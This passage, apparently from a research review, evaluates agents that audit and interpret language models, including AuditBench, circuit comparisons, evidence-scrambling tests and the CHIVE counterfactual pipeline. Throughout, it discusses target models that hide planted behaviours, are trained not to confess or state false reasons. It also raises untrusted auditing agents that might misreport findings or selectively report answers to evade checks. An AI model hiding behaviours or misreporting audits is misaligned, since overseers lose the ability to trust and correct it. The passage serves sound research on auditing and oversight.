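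The models also differ in how they explain their decisions. A third learned to give the true reasons, a third learned to give no reasons, and the rest learned to confidently state a false rule that cites only fields the real rule doesn't use.

Every method starts with the same ten inputs and the target's ten answers. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from them, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 further inputs. The score is the share of those 90 predictions that match the target's decisions. The baseline has only the ten examples, and each other method adds one kind of information about the same ten. If a white-box method beats the baseline, the improvement can't come from testing the target on more inputs.

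Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what such a method can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the target's explanation, W the white-box output, X a new input and Y the target's decision on it. For the best possible predictor,

accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about the decision that D, V and X do not. If the explanation already gives away the whole rule, W has nothing left to reveal and the gain must be zero, however sophisticated the tool.

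| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The target's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

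Asking the target model works best when the model tells the truth, but is worse than not asking when the model lies. Gradients and relevance patching help in all three conditions. The other white-box methods do not beat the baseline by more than the margin of error, which is about two points.

The gradient method measures how sensitive the decision is to each field. With Δ as the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", the importance of field j is

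s_j = Σ ‖∂Δ/∂e_t‖

where the sum runs over the tokens t that belong to the field, and e_t is the list of numbers that represents each token at the input. Relevance patching is a related method that traces the decision back through the network. Both track what the decision depends on. Zhong and colleagues found that, once they had allowed for which field it was and what value it held, whether the rule used a field explained a further 56 percent of the variation in relevance-patching scores. For the logit lens, the figure was 2 percent. Nearly half of the variation in its scores came simply from which field it was. The logit lens was reading the fact that the model had processed the price, say, which is true whether or not the price matters.

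This result helps interpret the AuditBench findings. An AuditBench agent may do badly with a sparse autoencoder because it rarely looks at the output. In Pando, GPT-5.1 always receives the method's output, so failing to look at it can't explain the poor results, and some readings contain little information about the decision.

Even the successful methods gave modest gains, and only on a simple kind of problem. When the rules used four fields, every language-model method scored between 56 and 61 percent, not far above guessing. The methods often identified which fields mattered but not the exact thresholds. Zhong and colleagues also set a coding agent to improve the best method. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, the agent had raised accuracy by one or two points and found no new source of information.

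### What these scores show

The AuditBench score measures how often the agent's list contains the right answer, but gives little information about how many wrong answers come with it. The agent has to submit ten guesses whatever it finds, so a successful run may contain one correct guess and nine false ones. It would also have to submit ten for a model with no hidden behaviour. A team using the agent on an unfamiliar model would have to test every guess, and AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate for models without hidden behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues' game is more informative about false alarms because it included two benign models. The human auditor estimated the chance that each was a saboteur at above zero but below 50 percent.

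Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show why clean models matter. They trained five models with hidden behaviours and five matching controls without them, then tried ten prompting techniques on all ten models, including versions of two that helped most in AuditBench. The controls appeared to reveal a hidden behaviour at rates indistinguishable from those of the models that had one. An agent that saw only one of these models could easily mistake such a response for evidence of a hidden behaviour.

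Allowing ten guesses also makes the benchmark vulnerable to memorisation. The 14 behaviours are public, so a backbone that had learned the list in training could name the same ten every time and score 10/14, or 71 percent, without running an experiment, which is higher than any result so far. A newer backbone's score would be hard to interpret unless someone had replaced the behaviours or checked that the agent's guesses followed from its evidence.

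A team can use a detection rate to decide how much reassurance to take from a search that finds nothing. Suppose it believes there is a 20 percent chance that a target hides some behaviour. It tests all ten of the agent's guesses and correctly rejects every one. If the agent would have named a real behaviour 58 percent of the time, the remaining chance is

(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 9.5 percent

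If the target resembles the hardest AuditBench models, where the agent succeeds about 22 percent of the time, the chance is still 16 percent. The team usually cannot tell which figure applies.

The planted behaviours may not be representative of natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal representations, which may make it easier to audit than a model whose unwanted behaviour emerged gradually from ordinary training. But training the model not to confess makes the planted behaviour harder to find than the many natural quirks that are not concealed. Tests on natural behaviour avoid this problem, but there is no known answer to check the agent's findings against.

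Some of the models may also lack the behaviours they are supposed to have. Kane and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original model did, with the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The models for flattery, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia were among those that failed. If a model barely shows its behaviour, an agent that misses it may have described the model correctly.

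The screening doesn't invalidate the main AuditBench results. Kane and colleagues tested smaller models built on Qwen3-14B, whereas the scores above come from models built on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of the Llama models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the original model did. But Kane and colleagues used a stricter test, and nobody has reported how many of the Llama models would pass it. A team that builds its own test models should run the stricter test first and drop any models that fail.

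Auditing games measure an agent's ability when it is trying to succeed. An untrusted backbone might recognise a well-known benchmark and work honestly there, then misreport what it finds in a model that matters to it. A good score is therefore weak evidence about any later finding. Planting false findings among real ones more directly tests the checks meant to catch them. Most games also test only whether the agent can identify what the target does. An agent could correctly report that a model criticises AI regulation and still be wrong about which features or attention heads are responsible.

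## Comparing the agent's explanations with published ones

When an agent makes a claim about particular attention heads, a team can compare it with what human researchers have published about the same heads. Developers often test research agents this way. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents try to rediscover 30 established findings about how language models behave. Even the strongest agents score below 50 out of 100, and scores vary widely between runs. Haklay and colleagues studied such comparisons in interpretability and found several ways they mislead.

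### Six published circuits

The comparison used six published circuit analyses. In each one, human researchers had listed the components behind a behaviour, grouped them by function and described what each group does.

| Task | The target model has to predict | Target model | Components | Groups | Share in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "Mary", after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
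| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than | A year later than the one mentioned | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | The last letter of "CEO" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | The colour of an object listed earlier | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | Which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

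The agent received 20 prompts for each task and explained the components one at a time. Its backbone, Claude Opus 4.1, then grouped the components by their explanations without running anything further. GPT-5, acting as the judge, read each explanation and chose the published group description that fitted best. The score was the share of components it matched to the right group. The judge scored the agent's descriptions of whole groups in the same way. A third score, which needed no judge, paired the agent's groups with the published ones to maximise the overlap and counted the components that fell in the right group.

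By these measures the agent looked competitive with the human researchers, though its explanations usually didn't match the published ones perfectly. The one-shot baseline, in which the same model made a single pass over fixed results, did about as well. Those results covered ten prompts and included patching with randomly chosen counterfactual prompts.

An agent can also get a fairly high score with very little work. If it gave every entity-tracking head the description of the largest group, it would be right 63 percent of the time. In the greater-than task, one published group contains all the attention heads and the other all the MLPs, so an agent could sort the components correctly by reading their names.

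### Published accounts can be wrong or partial

The comparison counts every disagreement as the agent's mistake, even though the published label is sometimes the doubtful one, as the dispute over the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M showed.

Entity tracking is a larger example. Human researchers had labelled 40 attention heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the box and copy it to the end of the prompt. The agent and the one-shot baseline both described several of these heads differently, so Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. The rate was 90 percent for one head and 2 percent for another. For head 24.5 (layer 24, head 5), the top prediction under the logit lens was a wrong object in 66 percent of cases.

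The label may still be reasonable for the group, because 40 heads can retrieve an object together even if each does so only occasionally. A patching test for heads that work against the right answer was also less damaging to the label, since no head failed it in more than 18 percent of examples. But an agent could lose a point for describing head 24.5 accurately and would gain one for repeating the published label.

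### The same conclusion from different evidence

For head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small, the agent tested many sentences unlike those it had been given, using other verbs, scenes with three people, and a company sending a proposal to a client. In its final report, it concluded that the head identifies the person who has not acted and makes that person's name more likely as the next word. It also reported that the head works only for human names, and that disabling it lowers the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16.

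The published label for this head is "name mover". A judge can match the report to that label whether or not the report's claim about human names is true, so that claim, the most original part of the report, goes unchecked. The one-shot baseline can get the same credit by writing one sentence, without any follow-up experiments.

Khan and colleagues found the same problem when they compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same backbone, on 31 small circuits. Both identified the circuit's overall task about 77 percent of the time, but Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the target model.

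A team wants to use the agent on circuits that nobody has explained. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that agents working on hypothesis-driven problems ignored evidence in 68 percent of transcripts and changed their beliefs after a refuted prediction in only 26 percent. An agent with those habits can do well on familiar problems, but its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

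### What the backbone remembered

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small is one of the best-known results in interpretability. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no tools or web access, and asked what it knew. Claude named the original paper and listed heads by layer and number. In the reply they print, Claude put 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups.

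The agent showed little sign of this knowledge while working. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. One exception was the one-shot baseline's explanation, which called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system scored perfectly despite this knowledge, so an imperfect score does not prove that a model is working from the evidence.

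Nothing suggests that Claude was hiding what it knew, since nobody asked it during the analysis. But a team whose agent is built on an untrusted model should be aware that a remembered result could easily be mistaken for an experimental one.

GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit. The agent's summary for head 9.9 begins with the layer and head number. If the judge's input included that number, it could have chosen the right group from memory without evaluating the explanation. A judge trained on the same papers as the agent may also make the same mistakes.

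Informed guessing is harder to detect than recall. Each time Claude was asked about the entity-tracking circuit, it said it didn't recognise it. It still outlined a plausible mechanism: link each object to its box, find the box in the question, and copy its object to the end. The human researchers had found broadly the same mechanism. Language models have only a few well-studied behaviours of this kind, and there are a limited number of sensible ways to perform them.

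Expectations can also affect how an agent interprets real data. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents the same numbers in different scenarios and found that the agents were more likely to confirm a claim they already considered likely. Some agents also searched more extensively or chose a different analysis when the scenario changed.

### Scrambling and reversing the evidence

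To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the results of the indirect-object experiments before the backbone saw them. For each result they made a scrambled copy, with the same numbers in random order, and mixed the two:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · scrambled result

At α = 0 the agent receives the real data, and at α = 1 it receives only noise. Accuracy stayed nearly level up to about α = 0.7 and then fell sharply for both the agent and the one-shot baseline. If the backbone were only reproducing the published circuit from memory, its accuracy should hardly change as α increases. Other random seeds gave similar curves.

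The fall rules out pure recitation, at least for this model and this task. The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret, because a result can be mostly noise and still be readable. Suppose the logit lens gives the right name a probability of 0.90. At α = 0.7 the name still gets about 0.27, while a random token gets 0.63. The random token changes from prompt to prompt, but a name from the sentence appears every time, so a careful reader could work out the pattern without remembering the paper. An agent that did remember the paper could produce the same flat stretch by filling in what the noisy data show only weakly.

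The agent may have reasoned its way to the answer from the clean results, or those results may have cued the backbone model to recall the published circuit. We would expect scrambling the results to lower accuracy in either case, so the drop doesn't show that the agent was reasoning.

Reversing the evidence gives a clearer test because the agent then has a specific different answer to find. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. They made versions of each dataset in which the evidence was intact, missing or pointing to another option, and confirmed every edit with a statistic chosen in advance. Claude agents answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the data and 83 percent without it. Only 41 percent of their answers were correct, were changed or flagged when the evidence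 was missing, and matched the evidence when it was reversed.

In one run the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the dataset and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this behaviour. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent. With the codes, agents followed reversed evidence in 93 percent of runs, up from 58 percent.

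An interpretability team could run a similar test on head 9.9 by swapping the two people's names in every result, so that the head appears to copy the giver. An agent that still reports that the head copies the recipient is not basing its answer on those results. The separate program that runs the tools can swap the names, but it has to do so everywhere. During development, one of the agents that Zhang and Li tested discovered an edit because an old file name remained inside a compressed file.

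Agents do better when the source is less famous. Wan and Zhu (2026) built the 52 tasks in *TwinLab-Bench* from real laboratory records, and sometimes changed the true answer without changing a word of the background material. The agent's conclusion followed the new answer in eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 could not recall the original conclusion of any task, and it passed none when it was not allowed to run experiments.

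### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change what the target model predicts. A head's weights have two parts. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it then adds to the residual stream. The researchers exchange each part separately and define the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

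dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the model's next-token predictions before and after the exchange, and it is zero if they are identical.

These distances show whether a proposed grouping puts similar heads together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

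s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. Random groupings tend to score below zero because b always refers to the nearest other group.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) | Rank correlation with published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
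| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

The last column gives the correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the published groups.

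The published groups scored better than random ones on every task, so the distance at least partly reflects function. On most tasks, groupings with better scores also matched the human researchers' groupings more closely. The score could therefore help a team choose among several runs of the same agent, which often differ a lot.

The score is much less convincing as a test of whether a grouping is right. On coloured objects, the published groups score 0.02, and the best runs of both systems beat them. On acronyms, the best runs score almost twice as high as the published groups. The systems may have found a better grouping, or the human researchers may have drawn a distinction that swapping weights does not capture, and we can't tell which from the score. On Pythia, the score was almost unrelated to agreement with the published groups. The greater-than task is missing because the method covers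 only attention heads, and all eight of that circuit's heads belong to one published group.

A more basic limitation is that the score depends only on how the agent groups the heads. An agent could sort them correctly and attach the wrong description to every group without lowering its score. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also look interchangeable, even if they do different things.

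Other scores that don't rely on a published answer can also mislead. One common score, faithfulness, measures how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness can be higher for the worse of two circuits of the same size produced by the same automated method.

Published work is more useful when the comparison rests on measurements. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to search 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features for the one that best represents a given concept. The researchers compared each choice with a feature selected by human experts, using texts and prompts that the agents had not seen. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, and the experts' features scored 85.6. The gap was widest in steering, where strengthening the feature should make the model express the concept.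 The best agent scored 31.5 on steering, and the experts' features scored 57.8.

For the concept "Portuguese", Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to English than to Portuguese in the agent's own tests (4.50 against 3.81). A judge comparing the agent's description with the published one would have accepted it because both said "Portuguese". Measuring how features behave also lets an agent improve on the published answer. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found a different Portuguese feature that steered slightly better than the one the experts chose.

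### Choosing a target the backbone cannot know

Before the agent starts, the team should prompt the agent's backbone model several times, without tools, for facts and guesses about the target model. The team can then score the answers as if they were findings. If the backbone gets 83 percent right without data and 95 percent with it, as in the gene study, the experiments added only 12 points.

It is useful if a model admits that it knows the published explanation, but a denial is only weak evidence that it doesn't. An untrusted model might hide what it knows, and Claude's outline of the entity-tracking circuit shows that a model can honestly deny knowing an explanation and still make a good guess at it.

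It is safer to use a target whose explanation the backbone cannot have read. For this reason, Khan and colleagues left the two indirect-object circuits out of their benchmark and used 84 less familiar ones. They then tried HyVE on a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers, which was published after the backbones' reported training cutoffs. They established the role of each of the circuit's ten components with their own interventions, and three people rated the agent's descriptions.

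| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small benchmark circuits, but here it often treated a suggestive logit-lens reading as proof that a component mattered. One circuit is too few to rank the models, and this one will not stay new, because the training data of later backbones may include descriptions of it.

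A team can also disguise a familiar target by renumbering the heads within a layer. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, because the model adds the heads' outputs together. A backbone that has memorised "head 9.9" would then have the wrong number. Like hiding the gene names, renumbering blocks recall of particular labels, but the backbone may still recognise the task from its prompts and guess the mechanism.

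The best target is a newly trained model that departs from the standard mechanism in some way, so that a good guess is only partly right. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used this approach with scientific formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light. The hidden law contained the published formula and something extra. All fourteen models recovered the published part, but none found the whole law.

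## Turning an explanation into predictions that can fail

If head 9.9 works only for human names, as the agent claims, then replacing its output in a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client should make almost no difference to the model's prediction of the next word. If it makes a large difference, the claim is wrong. A team can test any explanation this way as long as it rules something out. Researchers can rarely see the true cause of a behaviour to compare the explanation with it, but anyone with the target model can check the explanation's predictions on new inputs.

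### Scoring the label of a feature

The smallest explanations are labels for single features. To score a label, researchers give it to a language model (the scorer) along with some text, and measure how well the scorer predicts the feature's activity. In simulation, the method OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons, the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced methods that need less compute. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out those that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

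One way to summarise the scorer's answers is

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect scorer gets 1.

Suppose a feature responds to informal French in posts about computer problems, and its label is "technology and troubleshooting". The scorer reads five passages that activate the feature and five that don't. If the second five are unrelated texts, such as a recipe and a match report, the scorer gets all ten right, and balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + 1) = 1. If they are English posts about computer problems, the scorer accepts all ten, and balanced accuracy falls to ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5. Only the second set reveals that the label is too broad. The choice of score matters too. On the second set, F1 would be a respectable 0.67 and recall would be 1, even though the scorer accepted every passage. In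 two tests on vision models, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that recall never fell when a label covered inputs it should have left out, while F1 fell at least 98 percent of the time.

The counts in this example are invented, but the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* did study this feature. That agent starts from a label written in one pass. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that should not, and runs them through the target model. It then scores the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises the label where it scored worst. The first label for this feature was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions mentioned French, and all four ranked above the original.

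The overall results are less convincing than this case. A revised label came first for 64 percent of features when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 79 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent on Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label competed with four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time. Gemini and Claude were close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini was below it. These win rates therefore don't show that the agent improved the labels, though it may have improved many of them.

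The agent also writes its own control prompts. An untrusted backbone could choose easy ones, so someone else should write at least some of the controls and try to make the label fail.

Even when passages are well chosen, the number of marked tokens can reveal which ones activate the feature. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for feature labels. In tests of 500 GPT-2 features, passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number in the non-activating passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. A good fuzzing score on such data is therefore weak evidence that the label is right, although Chen did not find that the published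 rankings of features were wrong.

A simple control is to repeat the scoring with a label that belongs to a different feature. When Chen did this on passages cut at random points, the average correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, a difference that must come from the labels.

### Changing the prompt and counting again

Longer explanations give reasons for a model's behaviour. A counterfactual test checks such an explanation by changing one thing in the input and measuring whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates these tests with a four-stage pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

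1. **Sample.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer. The question stays fixed from then on, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies it to every answer.
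3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit, the target answers 30 more times and the pipeline measures the new rate.
4. **Verify.** A judge reads the experiments and scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the agent's explanation. The pipeline keeps investigations that average at least 8 over five readings.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing this function:

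randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min

Here random() returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for instance as 2 to 9. The investigating agent suspected that the parameter names caused the error, since "max" and "min" sound like the limits of a range. It renamed them "a" and "b", which leaves the calculation unchanged, and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The agent then tested rival explanations with further edits.

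| Version of the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original (max, min) | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed (a, b) | 3% |
| Only the first renamed (a, min) | 17% |
| Only the second renamed (max, offset) | 7% |
| Other names that suggest limits (upper, lower) | 57% |
| Original function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Original with a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

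The rest of the script wasn't the cause, because removing it made no real difference. The results for "upper" and "lower" are more informative than results for another neutral pair would have been. If Gemma had memorised a mistake about "max" and "min", the error should have disappeared with these names too.

Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims with known answers. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points, count it as false if the shift was at most 15, and discard it otherwise. Renaming both parameters shifted the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true.

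The wide gap protects the labels from sampling noise. A rate near 50 percent, measured on 30 answers, has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of roughly 25. A measured shift of 30 points could therefore reflect a true shift of 5 or 55. But the wide gap also excludes weaker causes from the claims. If a behaviour occurs 30 percent of the time, an edit that eliminates it lowers the rate by only 30 points, which falls short of 50.

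The written explanations are less reliable than the measured shifts. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they don't use them as correct answers. The judge in the fourth stage is another run of Opus 4.6, the model that investigated, and may share its blind spots, but the measurements don't depend on that judge. A team with an untrusted agent can divide the work the same way by letting the agent propose edits, having a separate program run them, and asking someone else to propose edits that the agent left out. The team should also check that each edit changes only one thing. About a tenth of the claims in CHIVE failed that check, often because an edit to a long prompt had accidentally changed something else.

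An investigation costs about $1.90 in calls to Claude, not counting the cost of running the target model.

### Reading activations did not improve the predictions

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims to test interpretability tools. If a tool reveals why a model behaved as it did, an agent with that tool should be better at predicting which edits matter. They gave a predicting agent the transcript and a claim, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, the agent could also call one of three tools that read the target's activations, up to five times.

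One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which returned the 15 most active features at each token with their labels. Another was an activation oracle, to which the agent could put questions. The third was a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a method from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA is a pair of language models. The first turns an activation h into a short text, and the second turns the text back into an approximation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

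‖h − ĥ‖²

so the text has to contain whatever the second model needs to recover the activation. Unlike an oracle, an NLA doesn't need a question.

The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
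|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for different numbers of tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

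The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The NLA text at that point was about generating examples of famous streamers. This explanation was plausible because xQc is a famous streamer, and it led the agent to conclude that the default didn't matter. The agent had given the right answer without the NLA.

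The tool outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. The causal link appeared in the NLA text that the agent read for three of 479 true claims, or 0.6 percent. Reading every token of the transcript would have raised this only to 1.2 percent. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of the true claims but also for 30 percent of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the agent could work out from the transcript.

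One likely reason is that each NLA text describes a single activation. That activation may contain information about the parameter names and the range, but "the names caused the error" is a statement about how the network got from the names to the range. NLA training rewards such a statement only if it helps to rebuild the activation.

It's also possible that the activations contain little information about causes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLA text reveals that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Their improved NLAs did better on most other tests but not on this one, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information may be missing. But Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that in two other models a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations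 directly) could tell whether a hint had caused the answer, although the NLA text never mentioned the hint. The information was therefore present, at least in those models. A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, so it can't replace a tool that suggests causes nobody has thought of.

### Why auditors can still find the same tools useful

Anthropic's auditors have had some clear successes with NLAs, including one with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such conversation, the NLA text referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its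 original language.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this account.

NLAs also helped in the auditing game whose target secretly tries to please a reward model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditing agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs without seeing any training data. Agents with other tools found it in less than 3 percent.

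These successes are compatible with CHIVE's null result because the tasks are different. The model in the auditing game had learned something that does not appear in an ordinary prompt. When it adds chocolate to a recipe and the NLA text mentions known biases of reward models, the auditor learns something that the prompt did not show. The behaviours in AuditBench were also planted, though tools that read activations had mixed results there. In CHIVE, by contrast, the causes are already in the prompt. Opus 4.8 can see that the parameters are called "max" and "min", and an NLA that lists the same names gives it no evidence about whether they matter.

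The auditors were also free to test their hypotheses. They used the NLA text to form a hypothesis, then checked it using training data, prompt edits or another tool. The agents in CHIVE had to decide which hypothesis was right without running an experiment, because the experiment would have given them the answer.

How much an NLA adds also depends on the model reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's author, and it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the essay. Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen did with either. The predicting agents in CHIVE were frontier models studying smaller ones, so they may have been able to infer most of what the tools could offer.

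The NLAs may not have been necessary even in the successful cases. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the published behaviours, including the Russian answers and the ignored calculator, to two older Claude models that could not have read about them. For every behaviour, both models named the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The test may have been too easy, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. But it suggests that the difficult part was often confirming the cause. Because the published cases were selected, they also don't show how often an NLA suggested a wrong cause.

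NLA text quoted in an agent's report is best treated as a lead. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï's experiments support this. Judges who read NLA text could usually tell which conversation it came from, but they were much worse at telling a true account of that conversation from one with a detail or two changed. On a scale where 0 means the text was no help and 100 means a perfect ranking, a language-model judge scored 12 for one target model and about 25 for the other. When given the conversation itself, it scored at least 92.

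Better training may reduce false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, limited the growth in false statements by training the NLA on the whole range of activations that a text could describe. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. This worked in a short final phase of training, but doing it throughout made the text vague and hedged, like a feature label that is too broad to be wrong.

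For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since repeated statements are more often true. Activation oracles need an extra precaution because simple rewordings of the question changed their scores by up to 10 percent. An untrusted agent could try several wordings and selectively report one answer, so the log should include every question.

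### Testing the mechanism itself

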